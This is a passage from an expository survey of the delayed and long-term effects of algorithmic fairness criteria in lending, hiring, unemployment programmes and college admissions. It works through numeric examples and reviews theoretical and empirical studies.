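Liu and colleagues then used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, set at 18% and 82% of the population, and used the data to estimate how often people in each group had repaid at each score. They assumed the score changes of +75 and −150 rather than estimating them.

When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, parity caused active harm, meaning that the Black group's mean score fell. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending gave that group similar results, and neither caused active harm. When the ratio of loss to profit was ten, none of the three policies caused active harm.

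The lending example suggests that parity is safer when the bank is more cautious. At a loss-to-profit ratio of ten, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.91, so without a constraint it lends to only 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Parity then sets a common rate of at most 40%, which is below the best rate for group A whatever the sizes of the groups. When group A makes up 20% of applicants, parity raises the group's mean change from 6.4 to 16.5.

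The active harm at a ratio of four appeared in a simulation using real scores and was not observed in borrowers. The simulation probably exaggerates the harm, because its default rates cover all of a person's accounts, and the chance of default on a new loan was much lower. With fewer defaults, lending to people with lower scores would do less damage, although the bank would also lend to more of them without a fairness constraint.

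### Underestimated scores

If the bank underrates group A, it lends to too few of its members, and a push towards more lending becomes more useful. Suppose the bank mistakes group A's 20 people at 0.85 for people at 0.75. Without a constraint, it lends to only 10% of the group, and the mean change drops from 14.6 to 6.4. Parity still leads to a lending rate of 50% when group A makes up 20% of applicants, and 70% when it makes up 10%. When group A makes up 10% of applicants, parity's mean change of 10.9 is worse than the unconstrained 14.6 the bank achieves with accurate estimates, but better than the 6.4 it achieves when it underrates the group.

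Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating group A's scores never raises its selection rate under unconstrained lending or parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the bank also underestimates the group's true positive rate. Underestimation therefore widens the range of cases in which a fairness constraint helps the group. The doubts about biased scores in the previous section matter as much for the group as for the selector.

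### Aiming at the group's outcome directly

The criteria can set the disadvantaged group's selection rate above or below the peak of the outcome curve, so Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the peak directly. The institution sets a limit on how much profit it will give up and, within that limit, chooses the policy that raises the group's mean the most. The best policy is again a cut-off. It selects at the rate where the curve peaks or, if that would exceed the limit, at the highest rate the limit allows.

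In the lending example, the bank would make 20 more loans in group A, to the people at 0.75, and change nothing in group B. This costs 5 units of profit.

| | Group A is 20% of applicants | Group A is 10% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: bank's loss | 25 units | 35 units |
| Parity: group A's mean change | 18.4 | 10.9 |
| Profit budget of 5 units: group A's mean change | 18.4 | 18.4 |

With a budget of only 2 units, the bank could make 8 of the 20 loans, and the mean change would be 16.1. Nobody in group B loses a loan. The calculation ignores group B's results, which is the main objection to the proposal from people who care about equal treatment. The selection rates remain 50% and 70%.

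The proposal also requires the bank to know what a loan does to each kind of borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) instead uses records of what happened to earlier applicants, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. Its algorithm reweights these records to estimate the effect of a new rule. If the old rule gave a certain kind of applicant a loan 20% of the time and the new rule would do so 60% of the time, the outcomes of those who got loans count three times. The algorithm then computes a cautious estimate of the new rule's effect on the group. It returns the rule only if that estimate meets the target, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

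This works only if the old rule sometimes made the decisions that the new rule would make. A bank with a strict cut-off has never lent to the people just below it, who are the ones a fairness constraint would add. The guarantee also assumes that conditions have not changed since the bank collected its records, which is a strong assumption when the records take years to gather.

### What if refusal does harm?

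Liu and colleagues assume that being refused a loan does not harm the applicant. They defend this for credit scores on the grounds that a failed application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. They also show how to drop the assumption, by measuring the effect of a loan against the effect of a refusal. Their results then still hold, provided that unconstrained lending does not lower the disadvantaged group's mean score.

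*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same model and credit data but subtracts 50 points from the score of everyone the lender refuses. The size of this penalty is an assumption, and it completely changes the results in the lending example.

| Lending rate in group A | Mean change if refusal costs nothing | Mean change if refusal costs 50 points |
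|---|---|---|
| 30% (no constraint) | +14.6 | −20.4 |
| 50% (parity, group A 20% of applicants) | +18.4 | −6.6 |
| 70% (parity, group A 10% of applicants) | +10.9 | −4.1 |

If a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, the unconstrained bank does active harm and the overshooting policy is the best of the three, because an applicant at 0.5 loses only 37.5 points on average with a loan. Lending to 70% of group A leaves the group better off than lending to 30% if a refusal lowers scores by only about 9.4 points or more. Whether parity harms the group in a case like this therefore depends on the size of the refusal penalty, which nobody in this literature has measured.

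### Averages, and a score that means different things

A group's mean score can rise even though some members' scores fall sharply. When parity adds the 20 people at 0.75, about 15 of them repay and gain 75 points each, and about 5 default and lose 150 each. The group's mean rises by 3.75 points. Liu and colleagues mention the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals as topics for further work.

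The model also assumes a single score that means the same thing for everybody. Even the 2003 data did not fit this assumption, because people with the same score repaid at different rates in the two groups, so the simulation had to account for the difference. In the version by Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender's most profitable cut-off was a score of about 655 for Black applicants and about 600 for white applicants. The assumption fits college admissions even less well, and Liu and colleagues doubt that one number could capture enough about a student.

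### When borrowers come back

A single round also leaves out what the lender gains or loses when the same people apply again with their new scores. Valdrighi and colleagues add that step, using the framework of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the population they describe. (The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the 2018 model fits this framework easily.)

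The bank expects to break even on an applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and their chance of repaying the next loan rises to, say, 0.85, the bank expects to make 0.25 units on that loan. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Lending today therefore adds an expected 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units of later profit, while refusing adds none, so a bank that lends slightly below its break-even point can end up with better customers.

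Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the 2003 data. The lender gave a weight between 0 and 1 to lowering the worse-off group's rejection rate, and the rest to its own results. When a repayment added 75 points, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that did at least as well on both the lender's result in the next round and the worse-off group's rejection rate, and better on at least one of them. This threshold was about 0.09 when a repayment added 37.5 points and 0.27 when it added 150.

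This comparison counts the lender's results only after the scores have changed, so it omits the initial loss on the extra loans. That loss is close to zero just below the break-even point but grows further below it, so the finding is strongest for small changes. The finding also depends on how the lender measures fairness. When the goal was to close the gap in rejection rates, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants, who made up 88% of the data, and then did best in the next round by giving fairness no weight.

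A lender can gain while its borrowers become worse off. In one test by Valdrighi and colleagues, scores could change only by falling after a default. The lender's goal was accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. As the lender approved more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores dropped, until refusing them became the correct decision. The lender's accuracy improved because its borrowers had become less creditworthy. A lender that counted only the profits and losses on its loans did not gain in this way.

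### What loans did to people near the cut-off

Some researchers have measured what happens to people a lender would normally have turned away, although none of the following studies compares disadvantaged groups with others. The most direct evidence comes from South Africa. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a lender that charged an annual rate of 200% on four-month loans. In late 2004, its loan officers picked out 787 new applicants whom they had rejected but did not consider hopeless. A computer chose 325 of them at random and prompted the officers to approve them, and the officers approved 53%.

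Six to twelve months later, people in the prompted group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They were also more depressed and stressed, but the average effect over all the outcomes was positive. After 15 to 27 months, they were more likely to have a credit score, but the scores themselves were no different. The loans also seem to have been profitable, though less so than the lender's usual ones, which suggests its cut-off had been too strict even for maximizing profit.

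These results count against two of the model's assumptions. The people who were less likely to get a loan lost jobs more often, so being refused a loan did harm. Borrowers' lives improved while their scores stayed the same, so the score was a poor proxy for welfare. In Nigeria, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) studied a digital lender that approved some applicants for small loans at random, regardless of credit score. After about three months, the approved applicants reported substantially higher well-being, but other measures of welfare had not changed significantly.

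Interest rates this high also weaken the guarantee about unconstrained lending. A South African borrower who repaid on time paid 47% of the principal in interest. A lender that lost the whole principal on every default, and had no other costs, would break even at a repayment rate of 68%. The simulated borrower breaks even at two thirds, so such a lender would be barely more cautious than its customers' interests require.

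British evidence suggests that a loan can lower a credit score even when the borrower repays. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a lender whose loans carried an average annualised rate of more than 700%. The lender randomly assigned applicants to loan officers, some more lenient than others, which let the researchers separate the effect of the loan from differences between people who get loans and people who don't. Taking a loan lowered the average applicant's credit score by 4.7%, about 25 points, within the same quarter. There was no sign of worse repayment in that time, so other lenders apparently treated the loan itself as a bad sign.

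The 2017 version also reported more defaults later. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021), found no effect on later repayment but found that borrowers got less credit from banks. Among applicants whose scores were already low, a loan did not change the score. In the 2018 model, by contrast, a score changes only because the borrower repays or defaults.

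Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used a strict cut-off to lend to people it could not assess by its usual methods. They compared applicants on either side of the cut-off. Those who qualified for a loan had lower credit scores afterwards, which counts as harm in the model, but there was only limited evidence that they had more unpaid debt, and some reported significant economic benefits.

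The benefits of a loan can also fade. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018) matched nearly all the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years to credit files and compared people just above and just below lenders' approval cut-offs. The loans eased borrowers' shortage of cash only briefly and led them to borrow more.

Average effects may hide opposite effects on different people. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports a randomised trial of an American loan designed to improve credit scores. On average, the offer changed neither people's scores nor their chance of having a score, but people who already had other loans did worse and people without any did better. A lender that picked marginal borrowers by score alone would miss this difference.

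## What happens when selection is repeated and people respond to it?

In the 2018 lending model, the bank decides once, and applicants do nothing except repay or default. Real applicants look ahead. Someone deciding whether to learn a trade considers how likely employers are to hire a trained person from their group, and employers consider how many people in that group have trained. A fairness rule changes what both sides expect, so it can change how many people are qualified.

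### How a stereotype can make itself true

Economists studied this problem well before computer scientists did. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model employers who fill skilled jobs and workers who decide beforehand whether to acquire the skill. The model has four steps:

- Each worker compares the cost of training with the better chance of a skilled job that it brings, and trains if the job is worth it. Costs differ between people, but they are spread in the same way in both groups.
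- Every worker takes a test, which reveals skill imperfectly.
- Employers form a belief about the share of each group that has trained, and set the lowest test result they will accept from that group.
- In equilibrium the beliefs are correct. The share of the group that trains in response to the standard is the share that employers assumed when they set it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The skilled job is worth the same to everyone, and training costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of the job. The test has three possible results.

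| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained workers | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Untrained workers | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Like the bank, an employer gains 1 from a trained worker in a skilled job and loses 4 from an untrained one, so it breaks even when 80% of the people it hires are trained. Employers with no constraint hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, and have to decide only about people with unclear results.

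If employers accept unclear results from group B, a trained member of the group is certain to get a job, and an untrained member has a 20% chance. Training adds 80 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for everyone whose training cost is below 80% of the job's value, and 80% of the group trains. Out of 100 people in the group, 60 get an unclear result, and 56 of those (93%) have trained, so employers are right to hire them.

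If employers reject unclear results from group A, a trained member of the group has a 30% chance of a job and an untrained one has none, so only 30% of the group trains. Out of 100 members, 35 get an unclear result, and 21 of those (60%) have trained, so employers are right to reject them too.

The groups have the same abilities, costs and test, and employers' beliefs about both groups are correct. Yet 84% of group B gets skilled jobs, compared with 9% of group A. An employer that began to accept unclear results from group A would lose 1 unit on each, and one more trained worker in group A would not change how employers interpret the test. Better contracts might change this outcome. For example, trained people with unclear results could vouch for their skill if they were able to post a bond that they would forfeit if they turned out to be unskilled.

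### Two outcomes of the same quota

Now suppose the law requires employers to hire the same share of each group for skilled jobs, and group B is ten times as large as group A. Employers would lose too much by turning away good workers in group B, so they raise group A's hiring rate to 84%. Two very different outcomes can satisfy this rule, and *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) calls them the benign and the patronising equilibrium.

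In the benign equilibrium, 80% of group A trains, employers accept unclear results from both groups, and the hiring rates match without further effort. In the patronising equilibrium, only 20% of group A trains. Of every 100 people in group A, 36 pass or get an unclear result, so employers fill the quota with 48 of the 64 who fail. A trained worker is certain to get a job, but an untrained one has an 80% chance. Training raises the chance of a job by only 20 percentage points, so only 20% of the group trains.

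| | Share of group A that trains | Share of group A in skilled jobs | Employers' gain per 100 people in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 30% | 9% | 9 |
| Quota, benign equilibrium | 80% | 84% | 64 |
| Quota, patronising equilibrium | 20% | 84% | −236 |

The patronising quota puts as many people from group A into skilled jobs as the benign one, but it leaves the group less skilled than it was without a quota. Coate and Loury prove more generally that affirmative action can lead employers to believe, correctly, that two groups that began as equals are now unequally productive.

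The outcome depends on how many people have trained when the quota takes effect. If 30% of group A has trained by then, employers have to hire 40 of the 56 people who fail. Training then adds only 23 percentage points to a worker's chance of being hired, so 23% of the next cohort trains, then 21%, and the share settles at 20%. To reach the benign equilibrium from there, workers would have to train because they expected an ordinary standard, and employers would have to trust them to do it.

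Kidd and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory, and their participants reached the benign equilibrium easily. Where theory predicted the patronising equilibrium, participants invested in skills more than expected. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in their working paper *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, attributed this to a certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure thing to a likely one. The explanation fits the example, where a trained worker is sure of a job and an untrained one has an 80% chance. The result is mildly encouraging for quotas, but participants in a laboratory do not have to spend years studying to gain skills.

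### Rules that need not last

In the example, a lower initial target works better than full parity. If employers must first hire 44% of group A, they can take the 9 people in every 100 who pass and the 35 with unclear results. Those who fail are still not hired, so training again raises the chance of being hired by 80 percentage points, and 80% of the next cohort trains. Employers lose 26 units per 100 people on the first cohort and gain 64 on each later one. After the first cohort, they want to accept unclear results even without the rule, so the government can drop it.

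Foster and Vohra (1992), in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, base their case on this kind of improvement. Their workers are also alike except for a label, and moving from the equilibrium in which employers discriminate to one in which they do not is a Pareto improvement, which makes some people better off and nobody worse off. In their example, employers' gain from group A rises from 9 to 64, every worker in group A has a better chance of a job, and nothing changes for group B. But this assumes that there are as many skilled jobs as skilled people. If the number of jobs is fixed, group A's gains come at group B's expense.

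*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) applies parity to only part of a career. Employers must hire equal shares of each group into a temporary labour market, but can then choose freely among those workers for permanent jobs, based on their records. As members of the disadvantaged group do well, the group's reputation improves and its next workers have more reason to invest in skills. Hu and Chen show that the rule need not be permanent and that, under some market conditions, everybody does at least as well as without it. Their design also seems less likely to lead to the patronising outcome, because an unskilled worker hired under the quota still has to earn the permanent job.

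All these results describe what could happen. Whether a temporary rule works in a real labour market depends on how strongly hiring standards affect people's decisions to train, and none of these models includes an estimate of that effect. It also depends on whether the inequality has the cause these models assume. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys models that explain group inequality and its persistence in quite different ways, and a rule designed for one cause may do nothing about another.

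### When the prize is worth less

Groups can put in unequal effort even if employers have no stereotypes. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a selector that measures merit accurately and applies one rule to everybody. The groups differ only in how much their members expect to gain from selection. Each person compares the effort required with the chance of selection multiplied by its value to them. People who expect to gain less therefore put in less effort, and fewer of them are selected. Such expectations can be realistic, since American women earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021.

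The two mechanisms can reinforce each other. In the hiring example, if employers accept unclear results from group A but the job is worth only 70% as much to its members, 56% of the group trains. Of those with unclear results, 82% have trained, so employers keep accepting them. If the pay gap is slightly larger and the job is worth 60% as much, 48% of the group trains, the trained share of those with unclear results falls to 76%, and employers start to reject them. Training then falls to 18%.

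Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal incentives either. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, cite a finding that equalising acceptance rates or true positive rates can widen the gap between groups' incentives to improve. They instead limit that gap directly and calculate upper bounds on the selector's loss under each limit. In their experiments on a census dataset, the selector lost most from the limit when the groups already differed in the characteristics that an outside body wanted people to improve.

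### When equal selection rates lead to equal qualifications

Selection can also change qualifications without anyone deliberately responding to it, because those selected gain experience, income and contacts that help their children or neighbours. In an extreme case, the share of a group that is qualified in the next generation equals the share selected in this one. If 20% of group A and 70% of group B are qualified now, selecting exactly the qualified people in every generation keeps those shares at 20% and 70%. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, so they are equally qualified one generation later.

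Whether that is good news depends on the common rate. At 60%, group A gains 40 points and group B loses 10. At 20%, group A gains nothing and group B loses 50. The earlier lending examples suggest that a selector keeps the common rate high when the advantaged group is large, but may cut it when that group is small.

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2019), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, analyse a more general version of this process. They find conditions under which the groups become equally qualified even if the selector ignores fairness. Under those conditions, imposing parity can upset the equality, or it can preserve it and even raise the selector's utility. In the cases they regard as more realistic, the gap persists without a constraint. Parity may close it, but the groups may settle at a lower level of qualification than before. They also identify cases where parity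 closes the gap and raises qualifications in every group. As with the hiring models, the outcome depends on how qualifications respond to selection, which the analysis takes as given.

### The price of fairness in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much a selector can lose in the worst case. They keep the 2018 model but use a different fairness criterion. After each round of decisions, the two groups' mean scores may differ by no more than a set limit, but their selection rates may differ by any amount.

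In a single round, a strict limit can eliminate nearly all of the selector's utility. Suppose everyone in group B is certain to repay, and everyone in the equally large group A repays with probability two thirds. Group B's mean score is 10 points higher, and the gap may not exceed 15 points. Each repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score, so the bank can lend to only one person in 15 in group B before the gap reaches the limit. Lending to group A does not help, because at a two-thirds repayment rate the loans leave the group's mean score unchanged and lose the bank money. The bank therefore loses 93% of its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the worst-case loss approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero.

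The same thing can happen when the groups are nearly identical. If 9,900 people with the same low score and almost no chance of repaying are added to every 100 in each group, the groups become 99% alike, but the bank still earns all its profit from the 100 good borrowers in group B. With a limit of 0.15 points, it can again lend to only one in 15 of them. But the limit has to be tight relative to the small share of people who differ. A limit of 1 point would cost this bank nothing. The result also applies only to selectors that refuse to make loans that are bad for both sides.

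Much of this loss comes from the criterion. A loan that a member of group B repays hurts nobody in group A, but it counts as unfair because it widens the gap in mean scores. Jabbari and Wang also give conditions under which the loss is smaller, mainly that the disadvantaged group contains enough profitable people to raise its own mean. Even then, the share of utility they guarantee the selector is always below an eighth, though the selector might keep much more in practice.

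Repeated selection changes the results because the selector can invest in people. In the example with 500 applicants, the bank expects to lose 0.25 units on a borrower with a 0.75 chance of repaying. Suppose each repayment moves a borrower up one row of that table, and the bank refuses anyone who has defaulted.

| | Chance that the borrower is still in good standing | Expected gain on the loan if made | Bank's running total |
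|---|---|---|---|
| First loan, at 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second loan, at 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Third loan, at 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.75 | +0.42 |

The bank is ahead by the third loan. Jabbari and Wang study policies that select everyone whose score is expected to rise, including people on whom the selector loses money at first. As their scores climb towards the maximum, the early losses become a shrinking fraction of the total, and the remaining gap between the groups comes only from people the selector never chooses. Jabbari and Wang prove that over a long enough run the selector does almost as well as it would under the best policy.

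The proof needs strong assumptions. In the version where scores change after every decision, the people selected must almost never fail. On a scale of 0 to 100, with a 10-point gap between the groups' more promising members, the permitted chance of failure is far below 10%, while the borrower in the table defaults 25% of the time. Each success must also cut the chance of failure by at least two thirds, nobody with the maximum score may fail, and anyone who fails once drops out. In the second version, each person gets many chances before their score changes, so luck averages out. This version needs weaker assumptions, but few lenders would make dozens of loans to somebody before updating their view. In both versions, the permitted gap must be wide enough to allow for the people nobody selects.

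Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, and their investment policy ended with a smaller gap between the groups and more total utility than a short-sighted policy that maximised each round's utility. This is less surprising given their payoffs. The selector gained 2 from a success and lost 2 from a failure, while a selected person's score rose by 2 or fell by 14. The short-sighted policy therefore accepted anyone with at least a 50% chance of success, although selection lowered scores on average for anyone with less than an 87.5% chance. This breaks the paper's own condition that selection should never be profitable when it harms the person selected. The investment policy probably did better partly by not selecting people whose scores would have fallen, which is different from taking a loss to help people improve. Because the population was synthetic, the result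 also does not show how long a real lender would wait to get its money back.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general result that includes the case of the bank that lends slightly below its break-even point and ends up with better customers. They start from the Pareto frontier that the selector sees before making any decisions, where each policy gives fairness a certain weight. They then let each policy change the population and compare the policies again, each on the population it has produced. A fairer policy can now match or beat a less fair one on both fairness and utility, although neither was better on both in the original data.

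The condition is that accepting a person at the break-even point, on whom the selector neither gains nor loses today, makes them, on average, a better prospect for the selector next time than rejecting them would. If it holds, every fairness weight below some positive level is a mistake, because some fairer policy on the frontier does at least as well on both goals and better on one. For a lender that counts only profits and losses, the condition is that repaying one loan raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next, since the lender can refuse anyone who defaults. The gain is larger if many people are near the break-even point.

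That condition is enough if fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, which Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian fairness. Under this measure, giving fairness more weight never raises any group's cut-off. If fairness means closing the gap between the groups, the selector may also raise the advantaged group's cut-off and turn away people who would have become better customers. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then outweigh this loss, and that group must not overtake the other, or a new gap opens.

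In the simulation with the 2003 credit scores, the cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600 when the lender cared about the worse-off group, but rose to 700 at a fairness weight of about 0.4 when the lender cared about the gap. At the smallest fairness weight that no higher weight could beat, the cut-off for Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to about 620 if a repayment added 37.5 points to a score, 580 if it added 75, and 550 if it added 150.

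These comparisons leave out the loss on the first loan, and including it narrows the range considerably. If a repayment raises the chance of repaying by 5 percentage points, a bank that adds up both rounds should lend to applicants whose probability of repaying is at least about 0.778, compared with 0.8 for one round. More rounds would lower the figure further. A bank with no interest in fairness would make the same calculation and lower its cut-off for both groups. In the simulation, caring about the worse-off group helps the lender because it lowers that group's cut-off, as planning ahead would do for both groups.

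The gain also disappears if repaying a loan does not make people better credit risks. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed how scores would change, and the evidence on real loans is not encouraging. In the South African experiment, the group that got more loans had no better scores one to two years later.

A small calculation explains why the lender in the earlier test became more accurate as its borrowers' scores dropped. Suppose a selector wants accurate decisions and counts a wrong refusal as equal to a wrong acceptance. For an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying, its best decision is wrong half the time. If it accepts the applicant and they repay, their score rises to 0.6, and the selector's later decisions about them are wrong 40% of the time. If they default, their score falls to 0.3 and the error rate is only 30%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so accepting the applicant lowers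 the expected error from 50% to 35%, and two thirds of that improvement comes from the cases where the applicant defaults.

A fairness measure can go wrong in the same way if it counts only refusals of people who would have succeeded. When refusal damages people's chances more than failure does, a policy that refuses more people can look fairer after a round of selection, because the people it refused have become less qualified and fewer of them count as wrongly refused.

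### Long-term unemployment in Switzerland

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, used records of real people to estimate how different policies would affect them. Their data covered about 100,000 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept the German-speaking regions and ran the simulation on 32,148 people. Of these, 41.4% (43.6% of women and 39.7% of men) were still out of work 12 months after starting a programme, or after a comparable date if they had none.

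The simulated employment office first predicted each person's risk of long-term unemployment, with no fairness constraint, with demographic parity between women and men, or with equal opportunity. It then ranked people by risk. One version put those at highest risk first, as is the practice in Flanders. Another followed an Austrian proposal and began with people in the middle of the risk range, on the theory that training is wasted on people with almost no chance of finding work. Finally, the office filled the places in its programmes, either at random or by giving each person the best programme still available. Zezulka and Genin estimated each programme's effect on each person. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, but had fewer than 900 places.

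With the highest-risk people first and the best programme for each, the results were as follows.

| | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points | 41.4% |
| Current places, no constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 38.6% |
| Current places, demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 38.6% |
| Current places, equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 38.6% |
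| Five times the places, no constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 | 34.6% |
| Five times the places, demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 34.5% |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 34.5% |

The constraints left a wider gap between women and men than having no constraint did. Women had a higher risk, so an office with no constraint gave them more of the useful places. Both fairness rules made women's risk scores more like men's, which understated women's need and moved places to men. In lending, equal selection rates usually mean more loans for the group that is worse off. Here, women were worse off but already had the higher selection rate, and the rules reduced it.

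Zezulka and Genin also conclude that the constraints made the programmes less effective at reducing unemployment overall, but their figures barely support this. The constraints changed who benefited, but the overall rate was the same with and without them at current capacity and slightly lower with them at five times that capacity.

Matching people to the right programme made much more difference. Without a fairness constraint, it lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.4 points compared with random allocation at current capacity, and by 3.7 points with five times the places. The Austrian ranking produced the same overall rate as the Flemish one, with a slightly wider gap between women and men.

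These results rest on better evidence than the lending simulations, because the programme effects are estimated from records. They still depend on the records capturing everything that influenced both which programme a person took and their chances of finding work. The simulation also assumes that a course works as well with five times as many people on it, which would be false if the course mainly helped participants get jobs ahead of other applicants. It covers a single round, on the assumption that the office's decisions do not change who becomes unemployed later. Zezulka and Genin admit that this assumption is strictly false but hope that the effect is small, because the unemployed are a small part of the workforce.

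When a policy works, its predictions no longer meet the fairness criterion they met before. Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men with a score of 0.6 will stay unemployed, and the office uses the score to give women more of the places in effective programmes. If only 45% of the women with that score then stay unemployed, the score no longer means the same thing for both groups, because the programmes helped. Zezulka and Genin draw on earlier work showing that fairness criteria that refer to outcomes generally stop being met once people act on the predictions.

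### Choosing the end state first

If a fairness criterion that holds today will not hold tomorrow, a policymaker could instead choose a long-term outcome for the population and search for a policy that leads there. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) shows how to do this for a bank that wants its two groups of customers to end up with the same distribution of credit scores. It models a customer's score as a Markov chain, in which the next score depends only on the current score, the bank's decision and the result of that decision. If every score can eventually lead to every other, and scores do not move in fixed cycles, each policy leads to one stable distribution wherever the population starts. The bank can then look for a policy whose stable distribution is the one it wants, and add conditions such as a minimum profit.

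This requires the bank to know how far scores move in each group after a repayment, a default and a refusal, and those movements have to stay the same over time. Other methods avoid this requirement by learning from trial and error, but they need a lot of data and repeated deployment on real applicants. If the assumed movements were wrong, the population would end up in a different state from the one intended. In the lending example, changing the assumed effect of a refusal from nothing to a loss of 50 points made the policy that did worst for group A the one that did best.

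## What changes when diversity is itself one of the goals?

A college that wants a diverse intake can include diversity in its utility function instead of following a rule about equal rates. It then looks for the policy that best combines admitting students who will succeed with admitting more students from a group it would otherwise rarely admit.

### A bonus for group membership

Corbett-Davies and Goel study this approach in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, written with Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan and Ravi Shroff. They value each admitted applicant at

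r + λ × (1 for a member of the target group, 0 for anyone else).

Here r is the applicant's probability of graduating if admitted, and the target group is the group the college wants to admit more of. The weight λ is how much expected success the college would give up to admit one more member of that group. At λ = 0.1, the college is indifferent between a member with a 0.6 chance of graduating and a non-member with a 0.7 chance.

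If the number of places is fixed, the college ranks everyone by this total and admits from the top until it is full. If the last person admitted has a total of t, the cut-off for r is t for non-members and t − λ for members. The cut-offs differ here because of the college's own goal, rather than a constraint as before.

Suppose a college has 110 places and 300 applicants, 100 from group A (the target group) and 200 from group B.

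| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest applicants | 30 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.95 |
| Middle | 20 at 0.6 | 50 at 0.45 |
| Weakest | 50 at 0.08 | 50 at 0.05 |
| Would graduate if admitted | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

The best policy depends on the weight:

| Weight λ | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 10 | 100 | 103 |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
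| 0.35 to 0.87 | 50 | 60 | 93 |
| Above 0.87 | 100 | 10 | 49.5 |

These policies and the mixtures between neighbouring rows are all on the Pareto frontier. For example, admitting 40 from A and 70 from B gives 96.5 expected graduates. The first 20 extra students from group A reduce the expected number of graduates by 3, and the next 20 reduce it by another 7.

With a constant weight, the fiftieth student from group A is as valuable as the fifth, which few colleges would accept. But a separate cut-off for each group is still optimal without this assumption, because however many people the college takes from each group, it does best to take the strongest. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that every policy on the frontier has one cut-off per group, provided the members of the admissions committee agree on who is worth admitting at all and rank applicants within each group in the same order. The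 members can disagree by any amount about the weight.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar frontier for a programme that pays for rides to court. It simulates 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, a budget of $10,000 and a cost of $5 a mile. As in Boston, the Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that maximised court appearances added 730 and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides added 710 appearances, under 3% fewer.

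### Two requirements and one free choice

The main theorem in the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that when a college adopts one of several well-known formal fairness criteria, some other policy would almost always give it a class that is both more diverse and better prepared.

Equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality. The college has 110 places to fill and sets one cut-off for each group, so the number of students it takes from group A determines the number it takes from group B. Equal opportunity requires about 31 students from A, but predictive equality requires about 17, so no pair of cut-offs that fills the 110 places can meet both.

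The college can therefore satisfy equalized odds only by abandoning the cut-off in at least one group. Its best option is to admit the 30 strongest applicants in A, 72 of the 100 applicants in B with a 0.95 chance of graduating, and 8 from B with a 0.45 chance. It then admits 60% of the would-be graduates and 10% of the would-be non-graduates in each group, but it has to turn away 28 applicants from B with a 0.95 chance while admitting 8 with a 0.45 chance.

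| Policy | Admitted from A | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive equality | 17 | 101.9 |
| Equal opportunity | 31 | 99.5 |
| Demographic parity | 37 | 97.7 |
| Equalized odds | 30 | 96.0 |
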